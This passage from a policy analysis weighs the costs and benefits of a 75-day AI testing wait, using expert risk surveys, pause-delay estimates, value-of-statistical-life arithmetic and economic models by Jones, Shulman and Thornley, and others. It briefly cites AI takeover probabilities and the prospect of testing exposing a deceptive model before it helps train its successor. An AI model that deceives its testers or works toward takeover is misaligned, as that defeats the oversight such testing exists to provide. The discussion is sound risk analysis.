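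Other groups asked about different outcomes. Researchers at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds, sharing the experts' reasoning with one another between rounds. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey of researchers on extinction or extreme disempowerment. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them look for the questions that divided them.

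| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 2% | 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| Four AI models, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 6% | 1.5% to 7.5% between models |
| Experts, superforecasters and public, Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% | 35 points between groups |
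| Researchers, Hanania | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% | Middle half from 1% to 25% |
| 272 experts, IDM | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | No single figure | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
| 22 participants, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among sceptics | A factor of about 170 |

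The experts' median estimate of the probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 was 0.3 per cent, and the AI models' median was 0.47 per cent. For 2100, the medians were 5 and 12.3 per cent respectively.

Developers' own documents warn of AI's risks more often than they quantify them. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google because they often reveal alarming or embarrassing facts. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote a risk report with information from several companies, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that it contains no quantitative estimates. Individual employees are more willing to give numbers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that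 AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from differences in the questions asked. An accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills 800 million, and extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, so averaging the rows would not be meaningful.

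People also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The experts' median for 2050 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Forecasters told the institute that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. The cautious forecasters have a poor record of predicting the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had overestimated it slightly. This is a reason to adjust the lower estimates upwards, though a forecaster who misjudged the speed of AI progress may still be right about how dangerous AI is.

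Forecasters also disagree about how society will respond. Some of the institute's respondents expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a tenth of humanity died, while others doubted it.

Who takes part also matters. All the concerned participants in the 22-person collaboration were specialists, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. Specialists may know more about the danger, or they may have entered the field because they already feared it, and the figures don't show which.

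Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes the deeper objection that no estimate of extinction risk comes from a validated method. This is hard to answer for extinction, which has no track record. The objection is weaker for smaller disasters, because forecasters can check predictions about them within a few years. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from the results.

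### Total risk and risk removed

Suppose everyone agreed that AI had a 2 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. That still wouldn't tell a regulator what the 75-day wait is worth, because most of the risk might remain with the wait in force. The quantity that matters is the risk removed:

*risk removed* = *R* × *k* × *f* − *D*

Here *R* is the total risk in the baseline, *k* is the share that comes from developers the standard covers, *f* is the fraction by which the standard cuts that share, and *D* is any risk it adds elsewhere, for example by helping a less careful rival.

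This example takes *R*, the total risk, as 2 per cent and uses invented figures for the rest. If half the risk comes from covered developers and the wait cuts that half by 5 per cent, it removes 0.05 percentage points. If the wait also adds 0.01 points elsewhere, the net reduction is 0.04 points, or one chance in 2,500, which is one-fiftieth of the total risk. If the wait cut the covered half by only 1 per cent, the net reduction would be zero, even with *R* still at 2 per cent.

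Surveys provide a good deal of evidence about *R* and very little about *f*. In the experts' slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans. A 75-day wait won't turn the rapid scenario into the slow one, so the gap between them doesn't measure what slowing down would achieve. The MIT experts did compare risks with and without cost-effective precautions, and the number of risks above 10 per cent fell from 18 to 5. That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers a whole collection of precautions rather than a single standard.

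The AI Futures Project offers a similar comparison for a strict safety regime. Its illustrative figures are a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed and around 40 per cent under the regime. Estimating the effect of the wait itself would require a forecast of how likely the catastrophe is if every frontier developer waits 75 days. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such conditional questions among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

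### How much time a delay buys

Researchers have made more progress on the narrower question of how long a precaution postpones dangerous capabilities. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project analyzed a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining Anthropic's next model, which the company had announced on 30 November. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In the group's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

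On that estimate, about 6 per cent of the six weeks becomes real delay, mainly because the estimate assumes that research and development continue in the meantime. When the training run starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes. A six-week pause delays progress by six weeks if progress then resumes at its old rate, and causes no delay if the developer catches up with where it would have been. AI Impacts expects a result between the two, and the AI Futures estimate is close to full catch-up.

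A recurring wait causes more delay, because it slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland reports that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

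The effect would be larger if a developer stopped the research as well as the training run, or if a regulator required the models used in research to be older (the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months). Limits on computing power might have an even larger effect. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That result assumes that better algorithms require more computing power for experiments, an assumption that rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone.

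Wider participation matters at least as much. If Anthropic alone starts six weeks late, a rival may reach the dangerous capability on the original date, and the public gains almost nothing. If all the American companies slow down, the delay is still limited by how quickly Chinese developers catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would take about a year if American developers stopped, so national measures can delay the capability by at most a year or so, while an international agreement could delay it by years or even decades.

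None of these figures measures a reduction in risk. A four-month delay helps only if people use it to make AI safer, as Amodei says. The figures also leave out what the tests might find. If 75 days of testing exposed a deceptive model before it could help train its successor, the benefit could be large even though the testing barely delayed AI development. The chance of such a finding may be a stronger argument for the wait than the extra time.

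### Developers outside the standard

A standard can make developers it doesn't cover more dangerous by giving them customers, staff or time to catch up. It can also slow them down if they depend on copying the developers it does cover. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese developers rely on American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, buy the same training data later at a lower price, and adopt methods that American researchers have already shown to work. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and the article estimates that they would trail by 13 or 14 months without this help.

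If that is right, American developers would lose less of their lead by slowing down than the length of the delay suggests. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or on AI's use in research, which include the 75-day wait, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back public releases would shrink it less, because there would be fewer new models to copy. Andrew Curran, quoted in Zvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, expected staggered releases to let Chinese developers start closing the gap immediately. ChinaTalk's reasoning is more convincing on capabilities, but Curran could still be right about competition for customers, who can only use models that are on sale.

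Security could change the result in either direction. If Chinese spies can steal a finished model, racing ahead gives China the same capability soon afterwards. If American companies instead waited and used the time to improve their security, they might end up with a longer lead.

### Errors and the evidence that exposes them

Analysts can easily count the same reduction in risk twice. Suppose the total risk is 2 per cent, and the wait and a programme of outside audits would each cut it by a quarter if adopted alone. Adding the two gives a reduction of 1 percentage point, but the true figure is 0.875 if they work independently and 0.5 if they catch exactly the same faults. Testers can measure the overlap by applying both checks to the same models and comparing the lists of faults. Double counting is harder to notice when forecasters have already assumed that governments will act. Their estimate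 of total risk then includes some of the benefit of a wait, and subtracting that benefit again overstates what the law achieves. Analysts can avoid this by asking forecasters which rules they assumed.

Another error is to assume that a standard doesn't change how rivals outside it behave. Evaluators could test this by comparing those rivals' test scores, chip purchases and release dates with forecasts recorded before the standard began. If the rivals catch up with the developers bound by the standard faster than forecast, the standard may have shifted some of the risk onto those rivals.

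Analysts also go wrong when they treat compliance as safety. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score for now. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, object that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text poorly and so stay within the limit without being any safer. Developers can also meet paperwork requirements without making their models safer. Zvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's SB 53 while keeping another of its own, and doubts that any required risk report would be hard to game.

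A developer could comply with the 75-day wait by leaving a new model idle, or by relabelling capabilities research as safety work, which Anthropic exempts from its own 14-day rule. Evaluators would see the relabelling in usage logs. To learn whether the models had become safer, they would need to run tests that the developer hadn't seen, and compare the results and the rate of serious incidents with those from before the wait.

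## Putting a money value on the risk removed

In the invented example above, the 75-day wait took 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500, off the risk that a tenth of humanity dies. The costs of the wait are in money, so to compare the two, an analyst has to put a money value on that reduction. Regulators already do this for car brakes and air pollution, using a figure called the value of a statistical life.

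### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the money people will give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with an additional one-in-10,000 risk of dying that year. On average, one of them will die from the added risk, and together they receive $10 million for bearing it, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

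American agencies estimate the money value of reducing risk mainly from wages. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, explains that economists look at how much more people earn for risky work, such as servicing nuclear reactors, and at what they pay for bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags. European agencies rely more on surveys that ask people what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, which lowers the wage estimates. Survey answers may be unreliable because people don't have to pay the amounts they give.

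Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary a good deal. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Work on AI risk often uses a round $10 million.

The $10 million figure describes how people trade money against small risks when nobody knows who will die. It does not put a price on any particular person, and the worker who takes $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 risk of death would not agree to be killed for $10 million.

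At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 covers the whole risk, so if the risk is spread over 20 years, the value comes to about $5,000 a year.

The 75-day wait cuts the probability of the disaster by one in 2,500, which is much less than 1 percentage point. If the disaster would kill a tenth of Americans, that cut lowers each American's risk of death by one in 25,000. This is worth $400 a person, or $136 billion for 340 million people. If the disaster would kill everyone, the same cut would be worth $4,000 a person, or $1.36 trillion in all.

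### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this arithmetic to a whole country's spending. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of people. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount for Covid, so he builds a model.

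The model has one representative person, who divides an income between consumption and making AI safer. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI may kill everyone. More spending makes that less likely. The person should keep spending until the satisfaction lost by giving up another dollar of consumption equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones writes the condition as

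*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones deliberately uses low values of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ*, and 180 for *v*. The last figure values a remaining life at $10 million, which is about 180 times average yearly consumption. The product of the three is 1.8 per cent.

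That leaves out diminishing returns, so the full model specifies how the risk falls as total spending *x* rises:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*ax*)

The starting risk is *δ*₀, the share of it that money can remove is *φ*, and *a* measures how quickly that share is removed as spending rises. In the baseline case, the starting risk is 1 per cent and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, according to Jones's slides from August 2025. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much AI risk a dollar removes.

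| Scenario in Jones's model | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, over ten years | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Twenty years until the danger | 10.2 | 0.62% |
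| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year was best in 65 per cent of the runs, although Jones gave no weight to future generations in them. Spending nothing was best in 33 per cent. When Jones counted one future generation as large as the present one, spending at least 1 per cent was best in 84 per cent of the runs.

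### What drives the result

The answer depends mostly on how large the risk is and how well money works against it. Optimal spending in the model would fall to zero if the removable share were a fifth of its baseline value, if spending were a fifth as effective, or if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent. The 65 per cent figure therefore depends on the ranges Jones chose. Jones drew effectiveness evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, which assumes that spending a year's GDP would, on average, remove about half of the removable risk.

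There also seems to be a mistake in the arithmetic. In the baseline case, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, but Jones values the removal of all the removable risk at 0.6 of a year's GDP. The model's recommended spending is therefore more than twice what complete success would be worth. The equation sets the consumption people lose in one year against the safety they get from ten years of spending, which appears to be the cause.

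If the equation counted ten years of both, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend would be zero. The rough figure of 1.8 per cent would fall to about 0.2 per cent. Large spending could still be worthwhile if the danger is greater than Jones assumes. With a starting risk of 5 per cent, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar would buy about $2 worth of safety.

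Jones still concludes in the published chapter that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is justified in most scenarios. A defender of an AI standard would do better to use the simpler part of the argument, the $100,000 value of removing a 1 per cent risk, and multiply it by an openly stated estimate of how much risk the standard removes.

### The discussants' objections

The two economists who commented on Jones's work were both sympathetic, and neither raised the problem of units. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls the case for significant investment seemingly "incontrovertible", but doubts that Covid is a good guide to what a country will pay. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. When the risk is extinction, countries have the same reason to free-ride as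 developers do, and some may take more risks if another country slows down.

Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, questions whether anyone can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, as the model does. Most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. This objection matters a great deal for the 75-day wait, which works partly by slowing development. Jones takes future income as given, so the model has no place for a cure that arrives late. (Jones's earlier work did treat the use of AI as the choice to be made.)

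Lashkari's slides also show how sensitive the right payment is to effectiveness. With a 1 per cent risk and the cautious value of 0.01 for *η*, it is about $1,000 a person, compared with nearly $14,000 (16 per cent of $86,000) in the baseline calibration. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison because its probabilities are easier to estimate and its disasters are more concrete. The United States spends roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on preventing it.

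### A package of measures against catastrophe

Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular list of measures would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their measures include better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put the cost at less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that the measures would together lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

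Shulman and Thornley then value that reduction for Americans alone:

1. If 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people die, each American's risk of dying is at least 5/9. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
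4. Shulman and Thornley treat the benefit as arriving only after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The package's benefits are about 1.6 times its costs, so it passes the cost-benefit test. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the package would pass even if only they were counted. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

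The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They may be right that this is a low bar, but it is a judgement. The package is also weak evidence about AI standards in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics.

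Shulman and Thornley's calculation is ultimately meant to show that governments can justify a lot of prevention without the total view. Some longtermists, people especially concerned with the far future, build their case on that view. Shulman and Thornley object that a government acting on it would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on a slightly dangerous technology, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would fund these measures by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would throw such a government out, and Shulman and Thornley think those voters would have good moral grounds to object.

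They also argue that adopting only the measures that pass the ordinary cost-benefit test would lose little, because the cheapest and most effective measures pass it and later ones add less. This drop is partly due to overlap between measures, as with the wait and outside audits, which leaves each new measure less risk to remove.

This is persuasive as political advice. A legislator can defend the 75-day wait to constituents as protection for them and their children, but would find it much harder to defend a 20-year wait on the ground that it makes trillions of later lives slightly more likely. But the argument about diminishing returns holds only if the best measures are cheap enough to pass, which may not be true for AI. If only a very long halt would remove most of the danger, the longtermist and the ordinary analyst would disagree about the measure that matters most.

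### Paying to remove a 10 per cent risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate how much consumption a planner acting for humanity would give up to avoid a much larger risk. In one case, AI takes over the economy and growth accelerates to between 5 and 40 per cent a year, but there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies immediately. To have the growth without the danger, the planner would give up about 70 per cent of consumption every year for ever in the mildest version, and more in all the others. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the share is 87.5 per cent.

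Rapid growth makes those figures less absurd than they sound. The planner is giving up most of a very large future income to be sure of living to enjoy the rest. If consumption grows at 30 per cent a year, someone who gives up 87.5 per cent of it is back to today's standard of living in about seven years.

Growiec and Prettner use logarithmic utility here, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The share worth paying then works out as

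1 − *e*^(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*))

where *p* is the risk, *g* the growth rate and *ρ* the discount rate. *C* is today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth no more than death. The published results fit a *C* of about 47,000, roughly what one gets by measuring yearly consumption in dollars and treating life as worthless at $1 a year. That is hard to defend. If people today consume 50 times the level at which life loses its value, the 87.5 per cent falls to 75 per cent, and the mildest case falls from about 70 per cent to 39 per cent.

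The sums are still huge, and Growiec and Prettner regard logarithmic utility as a cautious choice. With the stronger aversion to risk that most studies find, their planner would give up almost everything, or refuse to build the AI at all. However, their result doesn't apply to a regulator's decision on the wait. The planner pays to remove a 10 per cent risk completely, although no payment could make it certain that AI is safe. The wait in the invented example removes 0.04 points.

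### Small risks, large risks and income

Richard Posner, then a federal judge, warned in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) against applying the usual value of life to risks of a very different size. Estimates of that value come from risks of around one in 10,000. People may ignore a risk of one in a billion and pay nothing to remove it, while someone facing near-certain death might give up everything they own.

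For large risks, multiplying the value of a life by the probability of death overstates what people would pay to avoid the risk and understates what they would demand to accept it. At $10 million a life, a person should pay $1 million to avoid a 10 per cent risk of death and $5 million to avoid a 50 per cent risk, but most people don't have that much. The compensation they would demand has no such limit. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst asks what the public would pay developers to be careful or what developers would have to pay the public to accept the danger.

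The difficulty is milder for the 75-day wait than for Jones's 1 per cent, because a cut of one in 25,000 is fairly close to the risks in the wage studies. A standard that cut each person's risk of death by one in 50 million would be harder to value. The usual method gives 20 cents a person, or $68 million for the United States, although few people would notice the change or pay anything for it. The analyst can still use this figure, but should explain that it is extrapolated from the much larger risk reductions people have been seen to pay for.

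Willingness to pay also rises with income. Lashkari cites studies in which a 1 per cent rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about 0.5 to 1 per cent. If AI doubled everyone's income, a statistical life now valued at $10 million would be valued at between $14 million and $20 million, so a benefit that arrives after years of fast growth is worth more before discounting. Jones's baseline leaves out this growth and is conservative in that respect.

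Differences between countries are more troubling. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with European incomes. In a country with a tenth of American income, the same relationship puts the value of a life at between $1 million and about $3.2 million. Using local figures respects what people there would choose to spend on their own safety. But if rich countries choose how much AI risk everyone bears, using those figures makes a death in a poor country count for less because the victim was poor. American agencies normally use one average value for all Americans, whatever their income, and an analyst could do the same for the world. Publishing the results both ways would show how much the choice changes them.

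### When everyone dies together

Adding up individual valuations treats the death of 340 million people as 340 million separate deaths, and both discussants doubt that this describes extinction. A person who dies in a car crash leaves children, colleagues and unfinished work that others can take up. If everyone dies, those are lost too, and people may care a great deal about that loss even if miners' wages don't reflect it. Growiec and Prettner add a point from evolutionary theory. A family or a species can survive the deaths of some members because others reproduce, so they argue that humanity has reason to fear a risk that could kill everyone at once more than the same risk faced by each person independently.

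Evidence from government budgets supports a lower value. Chevalier examined US spending on protection from asteroids, another danger that could kill everyone. NASA and its partners spent $3 billion, on a generous estimate. Chevalier guesses that this halved the risk, which would have lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Dividing the cost by the expected number of lives saved gives an implied value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest.

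Chevalier's figure is probably too low, because it counts smaller asteroids that could destroy a city as if they would kill all Americans. Leaving them out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, still far below the usual value. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, but budgets are poor evidence of that, since voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge and each country would like others to pay. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 per cent of American adults said that NASA should not defend against asteroids.

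An analyst could reasonably use the plain sum in the main result and describe the rest in words. Multiplying the sum by some factor for the loss of humanity itself would bring the dispute between the total view and its rivals into what looks like a technical adjustment.

### Harms short of death

Many of the harms that a standard might prevent don't kill anyone, and some have obvious costs. If criminals use an AI model to lock a hospital's records, an analyst can add up the price of restoring them, the lost working time and the harm to patients whose treatment was late. Shulman and Thornley take the same approach to pandemics. They cite an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, a figure that doesn't depend on the odds of extinction.

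Lashkari lists other risks that are much harder to price: mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment that people find in work. Lost wages measure part of the harm from unemployment. There is no market price for keeping a political system, and when people are asked what they would pay to keep theirs, their answers are hard to interpret.

Growiec and Prettner count both extinction and permanent human disempowerment as "AI doom", and they assign both outcomes a value of zero in their calculations. But people who had lost control over their future might still live comfortably, or their lives might be worse than death. If the 75-day wait mainly prevents loss of control, valuing it by the number of deaths prevented could overstate or understate its benefit. It would be clearer to report the probability of permanent disempowerment separately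 and let legislators judge how bad it would be.

### Asking people what they would pay for others

Cordes proposes counting what Americans would pay to protect foreigners. Economists can try to estimate that amount with a survey, and they can do the same for protecting people not yet born. There are precedents for using such values. The Department of Justice, in an analysis of rules on disabled access, argued that the rules would be worth their cost if people who don't use wheelchairs were willing to pay even pennies for them. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if Americans would each give $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

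When surveys ask people what they would pay for a benefit, the answers often hardly change with its size. In a 1993 study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. They seem to have been expressing support for a good cause. People surveyed about AI might likewise offer $50 whether it would protect a million future lives or a billion. Dividing the payment by the number of lives would then give values per life that differ by a factor of a thousand.

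Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Shulman and Thornley report a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that nearly wiped out humanity. The share rose to 50 per cent when people were prompted to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were told to suppose that the future would be much better than the present. The prompts may have helped people to think more carefully, or they may have suggested the answer. Respondents also know that they will not be charged, and tend to promise more than they would pay.

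An analyst who adds these answers to the value of a statistical life can easily count the same benefit twice. If someone says in a survey that they would pay $300 for the 75-day wait, that amount probably covers their own safety, their children's and some concern for strangers. Adding the $400 for the cut in that person's own risk would count their safety again. If the survey questions mention only the safety, the answers will also overstate what the wait is worth to people who care about its drawbacks for others. Someone who would pay $20 to make strangers safer, for example, may also dislike making them wait longer for a medicine.

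## Counting the costs and who bears them

Delays to new medicines are probably the largest cost of a standard that slows AI development. This cost is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows what future AI systems will discover. The other costs resemble those of ordinary regulation.

### Costs to developers and customers

| Cost | Who bears it first | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and compliance | Developers | Staff time, computing time and auditors' fees beyond what developers would have spent anyway |
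| Delayed products | Customers | What customers pay for the newest model over an older one, for the length of the delay |
| Higher prices | Customers | Price changes for covered products, compared with similar products outside the standard |
| Weaker rivalry | Customers and new competitors | Profit margins, new entrants and the pace of improvement, before and after |
| Delayed medicine and science | People who are ill or old | Deaths and illness between the date a treatment would have arrived and the date it does |

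Developers' testing costs overlap with the higher prices subscribers pay. Suppose testing costs developers $2 a month for each subscriber, and they raise the price of a subscription from $20 to $22. Of 100 million subscribers, 5 million cancel. The other 95 million pay $190 million more a month, but that money covers the testing, so an analyst who adds both figures counts the same cost twice. The only further loss is what the service was worth to the 5 million beyond its old price, which is about $5 million a month if their valuations are spread evenly between $20 and $22.

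A shared waiting period could weaken competition between developers by removing the chance to gain business by moving faster, and joint work on testing could reveal rivals' plans to one another. If prices rise because developers compete less, the extra money goes from customers to shareholders. The national total of costs and benefits hardly changes, although customers are worse off.

The delay to customers depends on what the standard restricts. A developer can still sell a new model while testing it during the 75-day wait, but customers get the next model late, because the new one would have helped to build it.

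Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what customers would lose under much stricter rules. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. The model uses two AI Futures Project figures for development at full speed, a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover and 18 months for AI to go from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. Regulators cap the danger in each month and allow a delay of at most a year. The policy that Gan finds with the smallest loss to customers puts all computing power into safety research for 7.5 months, which leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

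Over two years, customers lose about half the value under the same policy. The five-year loss is proportionally smaller because computing power keeps growing, so most of the value comes late in the period. The loss also rises steeply if regulators can't rely on safety research to be productive. If they have to allow for research being about 30 per cent less productive than expected, customers lose 13 per cent of the value over five years and all of it in the first two.

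### How much risk faster growth is worth

Delay also postpones economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much danger a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, a country can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption by a rate *g* and brings a chance *δ* that everyone dies. Another year of AI is worth having as long as

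*δ* × *v* < *g*

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 per cent a year at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the country should run it until *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, it should never switch the AI on, because 2 per cent of 6 is 12 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent gain. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up".

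As people get richer, *v* rises, because another dollar matters less to them while another year of life still matters a great deal. The answer therefore depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under logarithmic utility, *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling of consumption adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, *v* reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the total risk of extinction is 4 per cent.

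In the second model, the country either adopts AI permanently, accepting a one-off risk of extinction, or never adopts it and grows at 2 per cent a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Satisfaction from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
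| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the middle row, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent, because satisfaction is already 6 units today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stand still, a society should accept at most a one-in-seven risk to reach that maximum. Ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk.

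Longer lives have a much larger effect. If AI halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk in the middle row rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction as being "in the same units". A second century of life may be worth about as much as the first, whereas a tenth car adds little to a life.

Giving later generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. In one calculation with unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy more. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. Because the result depends so heavily on lifespan, it is a poor guide to policy unless there is good evidence on how AI will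 affect medicine.

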